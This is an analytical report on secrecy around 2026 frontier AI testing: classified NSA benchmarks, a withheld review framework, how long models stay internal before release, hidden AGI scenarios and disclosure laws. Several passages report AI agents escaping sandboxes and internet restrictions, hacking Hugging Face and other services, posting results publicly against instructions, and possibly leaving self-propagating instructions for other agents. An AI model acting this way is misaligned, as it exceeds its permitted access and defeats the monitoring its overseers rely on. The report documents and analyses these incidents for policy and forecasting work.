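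The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. News reports often describe the period as the last month before public release. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. Officials would then know what the model can do two months before outside evaluators could start testing it.

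The order rules out any mandatory license for new models, but Christopher Koopman, who runs the think tank Abundance Institute, wrote that companies can decline the program but not the label. The NSA would need some access to test an unreleased model, so the label is probably hardest to avoid for models already on sale.

The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not cross the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks.

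### The framework that the White House withheld

The voluntary steps needed written rules, which officials call the framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which officials accepted was unclassified. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, a White House official explains that the rules being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This shows that officials were free to withhold the rules, but not what harm publishing them would do.

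Officials went through the framework with selected companies on 4 August, and people briefed on the meetings described some of it to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models, which only the developer controls, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs.

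The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Mitchell (2026) reported the next day in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering adding these models. Until they do, an open-weight model could be better at hacking than any covered model and still fall outside the framework, so a forecaster can't treat a model's absence from the program as a sign that it is safe. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that the excluded models include the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

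| Part of the system | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | Nothing, because it is classified |
| The threshold for a covered model | Nothing, because it is classified |
| The framework | Accounts from people briefed on it |
| The list of trusted partners | Nothing official |
| The order itself | The full text |

People who otherwise disagree about AI regulation criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worried about overregulation, complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation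 framework*). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

The campaign group Protect Democracy went to court on 1 September to get the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Its lawyers argue in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the framework appears to be unclassified and that the government has already shown it to private companies. None of the four agencies the group sued had produced any records by then. The White House still had not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

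The critics have the better case on this point. If officials can show the rules to several competing companies, it is hard to see how publishing them, with any sensitive passages removed, would help an attacker. Officials could have argued in early August that they were still discussing the details with industry, but that excuse weakens with time.

### The NSA as tester and customer

Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that he did not name the companies involved, say which models the agency uses or disclose whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could range from using a company's ordinary service to running a model inside a government network.

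The companies have been slightly more open. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and Forlini reports that officials also worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6. Outsiders can learn from these statements that the government saw a model early, but not what it found.

The NSA also wants to use the models it tests. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has been trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. If an agency hopes to use a model against foreign networks, it has a reason to keep the model's abilities secret, regardless of the risk to the public. It may also prefer a low threshold, since that would make more models eligible for early access.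 There is no public evidence that either motive has affected a decision, but outsiders cannot check.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money, but the government would still make the final decision. In 2002 the Department of Energy's experts had full clearance and were right about Iraq's aluminum tubes, but the CIA's view prevailed.

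### What outsiders have left

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's most open testing unit, but it now shares less about its tests. It used to publish some of its results. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes a May 2026 comparison in which CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and others on nine widely used public benchmarks. The same article notes that an interagency group under CAISI will test unreleased models but has not disclosed which benchmarks it plans to use.

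In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing where possible. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

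Some publication continues. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of chemistry risks, through a government partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Outside evaluators can also test models once companies release them, and state laws require some disclosures.

Evaluators might try to guess which models are covered from how companies release them. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is covered, and the company then gives it to selected partners first. If companies do this with 80% of covered models and 40% of the others (made-up figures), the chance rises to 67%. This evidence is fairly weak because companies have their own reasons for a slow release. For example, Anthropic was already holding back an early version of Mythos in April, before the order existed.

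### Senator Warner's account of Mythos

On 11 June 2026, at a hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. If this was literally true, it was one of the most important facts about AI made public that year.

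An anonymous US official later gave a milder account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official confirmed that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly secure government systems. The official said the model found some vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

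These accounts could describe the same test. If, to use made-up figures, Mythos found flaws in 18 of 20 systems but could exploit them in only six, the official would be right and Warner would be badly wrong. Someone summarizing that result in conversation could easily turn "found a way in" into "broke in".

The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but social media users then wrote that the NSA had confirmed a breach, although this was the government's own test, not an attack. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, regretted quoting Warner without caveats. He thought the remark shouldn't be taken literally, because the result surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions.

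Anthropic had publicly said that Mythos could find serious software flaws and work out how to exploit them on its own. It thought a general release would be too dangerous, so it gave a preview version to about 150 organizations working on cyber defense. This makes Warner's account more plausible, but Anthropic's claims were about software in general. A classified network has other protections, so a flaw in one program does not necessarily let an attacker in.

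More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were protesting against a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models. Many of them used AI models for security work and wanted to keep the best ones, which gave them a reason to play down the danger, but they also knew from experience what rival models could do.

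The letter does not contradict Warner, because Mythos could have broken into nearly every classified system even if other models could have done the same. In that case, the test would have revealed more about the weakness of the networks, or about AI models generally, than about Mythos. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart because there is no public information on how older models and human teams did on the same systems, how much access the testers gave Mythos at the start, or how much people helped it.

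Warner also had a reason to choose a striking example, since he was arguing for mandatory testing before release. In July he published the text of a bill on testing frontier models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). That motive doesn't mean he exaggerated, and the milder account supports the core of his claim. The NSA's silence isn't evidence either way, because it would probably have declined to comment whether he was right or wrong.

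A forecaster should accept that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in some secure government systems. The claim that it broke into almost all of them is much less certain, perhaps less than 50% likely, because the only named source heard it secondhand and the only other account leaves it out.

The Commerce Department's directive is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a secret is dramatic. Officials at first cited only a national security concern that they would not disclose. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In August, Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) said that officials had since described the concern as a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning a specific way around the model's safeguards. If that description is complete, people who assumed in mid-June that the secret reason was enormous were wrong.

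Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open about its own tests. Nolan reports that in July the institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations by two models during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors, and that it had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. Unlike Warner's listeners, readers of these results have enough information to see that the number doesn't measure how the models behave in normal use.

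### Earlier tests of nuclear and biological risk

Governments and AI companies had already tried keeping a test secret while publishing a summary. In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, to find out whether Anthropic's models could help someone build one. In August 2025, the company announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. It was right 96% of the time in preliminary tests.

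Anthropic did not publish the NNSA's findings about the models themselves. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said the agency had given it only high-level results and guidance. The public summary covers only the classifier, so a forecaster can use it to estimate how many dangerous conversations the classifier would miss, but not how much a model without the classifier would help someone build a bomb. The second estimate matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

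Britain published more about biology. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that it had asked several leading models more than 600 questions about chemistry and biology. Some answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute kept the questions secret and did not name the models, but its summary still gave forecasters a rough level of ability and a human comparison. Warner's account of Mythos lacks both.

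The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. American and British testers still published a joint report on one of Anthropic's models in November 2024, which covered some biological tests. Because no agreement required such reports, officials could later stop publishing them without breaking a promise.

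### Whether the tests should stay secret

The strongest reason for secrecy is that developers can train a model on a published test. Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 50. A model that can solve only 40 would score 70 if its training data happened to include solutions to half of the others. A company that wanted to avoid the label could instead train a model that can solve 70 tasks to fail or refuse most of the published ones, so that it scored 20 but was just as dangerous. The incentive to score low makes secrecy more valuable for this test than for an ordinary benchmark, on which every company wants a high score.

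An attacker could also learn from the tasks what the NSA is afraid of. If many of the tasks involved one type of equipment, a foreign intelligence service would have a good idea where to look for weaknesses. The concern is stronger for tests on real classified networks, because the results are a list of weaknesses to repair.

Both arguments justify hiding the tasks, but they are much weaker as reasons to hide the scores. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST took a middle course in July, when it announced a platform that grades models on data that only the platform provides. Publishing scores does carry some risk. Foreign spies would learn from a very high score which model to steal, and a company that saw enough scores and decisions could work out the threshold. But rivals can already learn a good deal by using the models after release.

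However, errors in a secret test may go uncorrected for years. GPT-4 Turbo's first score at exploiting software flaws was misleadingly low, and researchers corrected it only because they could repeat the test. If that score had come from a classified benchmark, the NSA might have concluded that the model was harmless, and no outsider could have shown otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using assessors with security clearances, which would reduce this risk without revealing the tasks.

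Classified tests would not help forecasters, though, because their findings would be secret too. Suppose 1,000 people forecast whether the NSA will label at least one model a covered frontier model by the end of 2026. If the answer stays classified, they can't find out who was right or learn from their mistakes. Miller could score American nuclear estimates from the 1950s and 1960s only because the government eventually declassified them.

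AI test scores should be easier to declassify than those estimates were. A model's score loses much of its value to an attacker once better models are widely available, which now takes months or a few years instead of decades. The NSA could publish each model's score, label and test conditions after two years, but keep the tasks and any flaws in government networks secret. Publication would come too late to warn anyone about a particular model, but it would let outsiders check the NSA's judgment and their own forecasts.

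## Unreleased models and secret AI projects

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models. Independent testers mostly work with released models, so their results lag behind the newest models. Forecasters depend largely on what the companies disclose later to estimate that lag.

### How far public models lag behind

In the known cases, companies had a model for a few weeks to about six months before the public heard of it or could use it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in March 2023, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Outside testers had GPT-5 for three weeks before its release in August 2025, but OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026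 and announced the model six weeks later.

Companies also take time to disclose incidents and decisions. The table gives four examples from 2026.

| What happened | Date | Company's announcement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use | 24 February | 7 April | 42 days |
| OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability | 7 August | 18 August | 11 days |
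| An OpenAI agent got past its internet restrictions | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |
| OpenAI resumed training its most capable models | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

In the September incident, an agent in a training run was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The company stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

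OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, an agent took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

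OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported this more than three weeks later. OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October. Someone who assumed in mid-October that the most advanced training was still on hold would therefore have been wrong. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks during the summer, and disclosed the pause only after it ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

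The summer pause followed a more serious incident in July. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards when the models broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says that an unreleased model was responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. People who had studied only released models could not have tested the unreleased model responsible.

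Companies can be quicker to announce a model's successes than its failures. In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. About two months later, on 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused its staff's access to the same model because the model kept working around restrictions. The company had restored limited access several weeks before this disclosure.

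Most of these delays are shorter than the three to nine months that the AI Futures Project guessed was typical. But the guessed period starts when a capability first exists, which may be well before staff begin using the model. The known delays also come only from companies that eventually made an announcement, and an announcement alone doesn't let outsiders test the model.

A short delay matters more when models improve quickly. Suppose that the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months. A company whose internal model is six weeks ahead can then complete tasks about 27% longer than the public can, and one that is nine months ahead can complete tasks almost five times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, even the six-week lead would mean tasks about 2.6 times as long. (The doubling times are made up.)

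### Would a company hide the first AGI?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects the first company to build AGI to keep it secret for months while using it to develop more powerful systems. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster work by competitors and a government order to slow down or stop. The secret would also be easier to keep than in earlier secret projects, because AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know.

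In this scenario, a few dozen people would check whether the system was safe, and only company leaders and a few government officials would read their reports. Kokotajlo thinks the leaders would tell the White House about the project even if they had bad intentions. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one already involved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor.

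Kokotajlo thinks such a small group would most likely misjudge whether the AI was safe. Even if the group judged correctly, it could end up with unprecedented power. He used to think openness would make matters worse by intensifying the race between companies. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and the Chinese government to find out whatever the American public knows.

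He says he isn't confident in all this. He says he could be wrong if, for example, AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, because a company would then find it hard to hide.

Other researchers disagree about whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company.

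Competition, mentioned in 12 interviews, was the most common reason for expecting companies not to release models able to do AI research. A company that sold such a model would help its rivals catch up. Researchers in 10 interviews mentioned the shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do as much work as researchers paid $1,000,000, in which case a company would gain more by using the model than by renting it out.

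Financial pressure against keeping models secret came up in 10 interviews. One startup founder said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want revenue to grow. In seven interviews, researchers thought the government might step in to stop a company from keeping such a model to itself. Some also expected insiders to leak important milestones, or companies to boast about them.

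Not all of these objections count against Kokotajlo's argument, because a company can withhold a model without hiding that it exists. Financial pressure is a reason to sell something, but one researcher predicted that companies would keep their best model and sell cheaper ones trained on its outputs, which would bring in revenue without revealing it. Leaks and boasting are stronger objections, since the public would learn from either that the model exists, even if nobody outside the company could use it.

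Companies' behavior in 2026 fits the boasting objection. OpenAI announced its geometry result and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing either model to the general public. But a company that announces a mathematical proof is much less likely to be ordered to stop by a government than one that announces AI has replaced its research staff, so Kokotajlo's prediction hasn't been properly tested yet.

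The interview study doesn't settle the question either. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part. The interviewers found some of them through personal contacts and used an AI model, Claude, to help sort the answers into categories. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, the margin of error on "half" would be about 22 percentage points either way. A forecaster should probably expect companies to withhold their best research models for some time, but be less confident that companies could hide them for many months.

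### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can look for several signs of an unreleased model or a secret project.

| Sign | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power use | Roughly how much computing an owner could be doing | Which models the computers are running |
| Chip purchases | Who could train a large model | What the buyer does with the chips |
| Hiring | Which problems an organization is working on | Whether the work has succeeded |
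| Leaks | Particular results or plans | The context, and often whether the story is true |
| Whistleblowers | Conduct that insiders think is dangerous or illegal | Problems that nobody inside has noticed |
| Past delays between internal use and release | How far ahead internal models usually are | Any recent decision to keep models secret for longer |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how governments could catch a country secretly breaking an AI treaty. They gave their top feasibility rating, "high", to satellite pictures, financial intelligence, human sources and tracking relevant experts. They thought governments could set up each in less than a year.

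A "high" rating means only that there is no major technical obstacle to using the method, not that the method would find most secret projects. Scher and Thiergart assumed that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They had low confidence in most of the ratings.

Their comments on the individual methods are less encouraging. Satellite images can show a data center being built, but probably not whether it contains AI chips or ordinary ones. Power use is a good sign of a very large project, since 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips need about 130 megawatts. But 5,000 of them need only about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and hundreds of ordinary data centers use more than that. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6 times each year, so after three years the same computing would need only a quarter of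 the power.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for hidden buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. Chips already in use were harder to track, because there were millions of them and no central record of where they were. Purchase records would help locate them but wouldn't show what the buyers later trained.

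OpenAI and Google are known to have large data centers, and satellite pictures can help outsiders estimate an upper limit on their computing capacity. But if a company moved half its chips from serving customers to running an unreleased research model, the buildings would look the same and use about as much electricity. These data centers are dual-use, like the Soviet factories that could make either vaccines or weapons.

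Outsiders can learn more about a company's intentions from its hiring. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to advanced AI or chip projects, so a government could notice if many of them moved to the same place. In 1942, Georgy Flyorov similarly inferred that a secret atomic bomb project existed after noticing that physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Hiring will become a weaker sign if Kokotajlo is right that AI will do more of the research, because a secret project would need few new staff.

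Leaks can reveal much more than buildings or job advertisements, but they are less likely when fewer people know the secret. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each month (a made-up figure), independently of the others. If 1,000 people know, the chance of at least one leak within six months is 99.8%. If only 50 know, it is 26%. A company that limits a project to a few dozen people, as Kokotajlo expects, could have a good chance of keeping it secret for six months.

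A leak may also be false, or only partly true. On 16 September 2026 Andrew Yang, a former US presidential candidate, said an anonymous laboratory head had told him that the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident might have left instructions around the internet that would make other AI systems copy them. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI did not confirm this. Nine days after Yang's statement, OpenAI published research showing that instructions of this kind can spread between AI agents in simulations, but said it had seen no effects in the real world. The research made the rumor more plausible, but it was not evidence that the agents had left such instructions.

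Whistleblowers are usually better sources than anonymous rumors because investigators can question them and ask for documents. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews could check a wide range of claims, including claims about models outsiders can't see. Vladimir Pasechnik's information about Biopreparat was valuable for the same reason. But he defected about 15 years after Biopreparat began, and an AI company would need to keep its secret for only a few months.

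Unreleased models can also leave traces outside the company. In one internal test, OpenAI told its long-running model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model got around its restrictions and also posted the results on a public coding website. According to OpenAI, staff quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

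Such traces are easy to miss. In July and August 2026 Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test. 北京商报 reports that two affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

### What companies must disclose

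California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover the risks of internal deployment in almost identical words, and the European Union's rules partly overlap with them.

| Rules | What a company must disclose about internal use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A public framework for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, and regular reports on those risks | No minimum standard for the framework |
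| The EU's AI Act | Nothing explicit, although companies must assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models | Unclear whether it covers internal use |
| The EU's Code of Practice | A description for EU officials of how the company has used the model, including to develop or test other models | Applies only to companies that sign it |

Under the California and New York laws, the framework must explain how the company deals with the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Companies can remove sensitive passages before publishing the framework. They must review whether their safeguards are adequate before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. The laws require companies to follow their own frameworks but let each company decide how strict its framework is.

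The regular reports are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. That may be too slow to catch models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used for six weeks before announcing it. If reports are due every 13 weeks and a six-week period of internal use starts at a random time, there is only a 46% chance that a report falls within that period. Officials would be much more likely to hear about a model that a company kept secret for nine months, because three reports would normally be due in that time. But the public might still not hear about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies must make public about internal deployments.

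Incident reports are due sooner. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an immediate risk of death or serious injury. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is. These reports go to officials, so outside forecasters may not learn what they contain.

The EU code is the most useful of these rules for finding out whether AI is speeding up AI research. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk that companies must assess, and it counts a company's own use of a model as "use". A company that signed the code could still dispute how much detail it has to give, but it would struggle to argue that the code doesn't cover its internal models.

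OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the legal requirements. It overlaps with the company's older Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Readers who see that a model is below a danger threshold therefore need to check which document the threshold comes from.

### What the 2026 proposals would add

Delaney and colleagues want companies to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The company would have to argue that using the model is safe. Such a rule would have required a report on Mythos Preview in February, when Anthropic's staff started using it, regardless of when the next quarterly report was due.

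The report would cover the danger that the AI itself misbehaves and the danger that an employee misuses or steals it. For each, the company would set out the evidence on means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving AI, this would include test scores (means), any past attempts to cheat or deceive (motive), and the systems the model can reach (opportunity). Delaney and colleagues propose sending most of the material about employees to regulators in confidence, because it could help a thief.

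Charnock and colleagues propose a more specific list, under the headings of capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Companies would update their models' test scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Several items on the list would tell forecasters things that they can't learn from satellites or job advertisements:

- how internal models score on tests of AI research and programming
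- how much of the company's internal computing goes to these models
- whether the models usually work without human direction for minutes, hours or days
- how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews

If the share of a company's computing used by internal models rose from 10% to 40% in six months, for example, that would be a sign that AI was doing more of the company's research, though the company might simply be running more tests.

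Companies can reasonably object that publishing all this could reveal their plans to competitors, and that news of a large shift toward internal research might push rivals to make the same shift. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or outside auditors who have promised confidentiality. Anthropic has already published some information of this kind, including a report of an average fourfold increase in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview.

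Kokotajlo's proposals go further. Once a company's models reached an agreed score, it would have to publish the best results of its internal models. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was using, and let its employees criticize its safety arguments in public. These rules would make a secret AGI project almost impossible for a company that obeyed them. They are also much more than any company is likely to accept voluntarily, and Kokotajlo admits that they would help some bad actors learn things sooner.

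All these reports are limited to what the company knows. OpenAI's tests did not reveal how its long-running model would behave, and the company found out only when its staff started using the model. OpenAI could have written a completely honest risk report before then and still missed the problem.

Outside experts working inside a company could catch some of these mistakes. Charnock and colleagues describe how an employee of METR, an organization that tests AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organizations would evaluate its models and safeguards on site.

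The assessments at OpenAI are the closest thing AI companies have to the inspections that made nuclear estimates more accurate. But OpenAI invited the assessors, and a company with something to hide could choose not to.

A secret government project would be even harder to discover. Disclosure laws written for companies might not apply to it, and a government doesn't need to publicize its progress to attract investors or customers. The project would still need chips, electricity and skilled people, so foreign intelligence services might find it even if the country's own citizens did not.

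## Forecasting and planning when the answer stays secret

Forecasters have to estimate whether a secret program exists without being able to inspect it, and officials have to decide what to do before they know the answer. Researchers have tested several methods that could help, but mostly on questions whose answers became public.

### Whether secret information helps

One option is to defer to people with security clearances, but it isn't clear how much better those people forecast. The best-known evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran from 2011 to 2015. A university team called the Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events, and named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Intelligence analysts forecast many of the same events on a classified prediction market. Traders buy and sell shares that pay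 out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, call it a misconception that talented amateurs beat professionals with secrets. Many people have treated a November 2013 report by the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius as proof of this claim. He wrote that the top volunteers had done about 30% better than analysts who could read intercepted messages.

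The claim's main support is an unpublished paper by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and his colleagues, who compared the two groups on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method had an average error score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' market's 0.23. But that method adjusted the amateurs' forecasts with a formula, which gave extra weight to volunteers with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

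Pushing the average forecast further from 50% makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%, and each then sees an independent clue that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all three clues should say 93%.

Without the formula, the volunteers had no clear advantage. Their prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 35% therefore probably came from the formula, but Leech and Yagudin found no study that also applied it to the analysts' forecasts.

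Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, accepts part of this criticism. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that they have no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst, because the winning method mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so he can't have been quoting the final result.

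Other differences between the groups also make them hard to compare. In the discussion below Leech and Yagudin's article, the researcher Christian Ruhl suggests that analysts may have treated the market as a game and bet on subjects outside their expertise. A classified market also has fewer traders, which makes its prices less reliable. Ruhl adds that people tend to trust information more because it is secret, which could make analysts less accurate.

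In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared the analysts' market with the agencies' written reports. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities they implied for 99 events. The market's forecasts were on average 11 percentage points closer to the truth than these estimates. But Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is…*, found that the five analysts' own forecasts, made alone before they read the reports, were as accurate as the market's. After they read the reports, their own forecasts were slightly more accurate than the market's, though the difference could have been due to chance.

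The readers may have done badly only because they guessed wrong about what the reports meant. Their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points on 22 of the 83 questions that more than one of them judged. Mandel also found that their interpretations closely followed their own opinions, so the study doesn't show how accurate the reports were.

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, says that people with access to classified information forecast no better than outsiders. That may be true of questions like those in the tournament. But IARPA could only give the public questions whose answers would appear in the news, and secrets probably matter least for these.

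An official who has read a state laboratory's results knows whether it can already break a certain type of encryption. No formula for combining the forecasts of a thousand outsiders can supply that knowledge. Access to secret evidence helps much less when the evidence is ambiguous or false, as it was about Iraq's weapons in 2002. Forecasters should therefore defer to officials who have direct evidence of the technology, but much less to those who have only read more rumors about it.

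### Overconfident officials

National security officials tend to be too sure of their first impressions. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most questions were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

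| Chance the officials gave | How often the statement was true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers were much better calibrated. When they gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time.

The officials had some knowledge, because the statements they considered more likely were true more often. But they were so overconfident that 68% of them would have scored better by answering "50%" to every question. Friedman calculates that 96% would have improved their scores by making every judgment less certain.

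They were also more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Their 90% judgments were off by 33 percentage points and their 10% judgments by 22. Friedman thinks this tendency may help explain why governments exaggerate threats.

The right correction to an official's "90%" depends on how common true statements are, so a reader can't convert every "90%" into 57%. Suppose half the statements in the survey were true. An official's "90%" was then weak evidence, raising the chance only from 50% to 57%. If the same official also said "90%" about a type of secret program that exists in only one case in ten, the chance should rise from 10% to about 13%.

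These were quick answers to a survey, however, whereas a formal estimate goes through weeks of argument and review. Friedman cites a study that found 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts to be underconfident. American nuclear estimates were overconfident in the 1950s but improved once the agencies had seen their mistakes. So an official's remark at a hearing deserves much more skepticism than a reviewed estimate.

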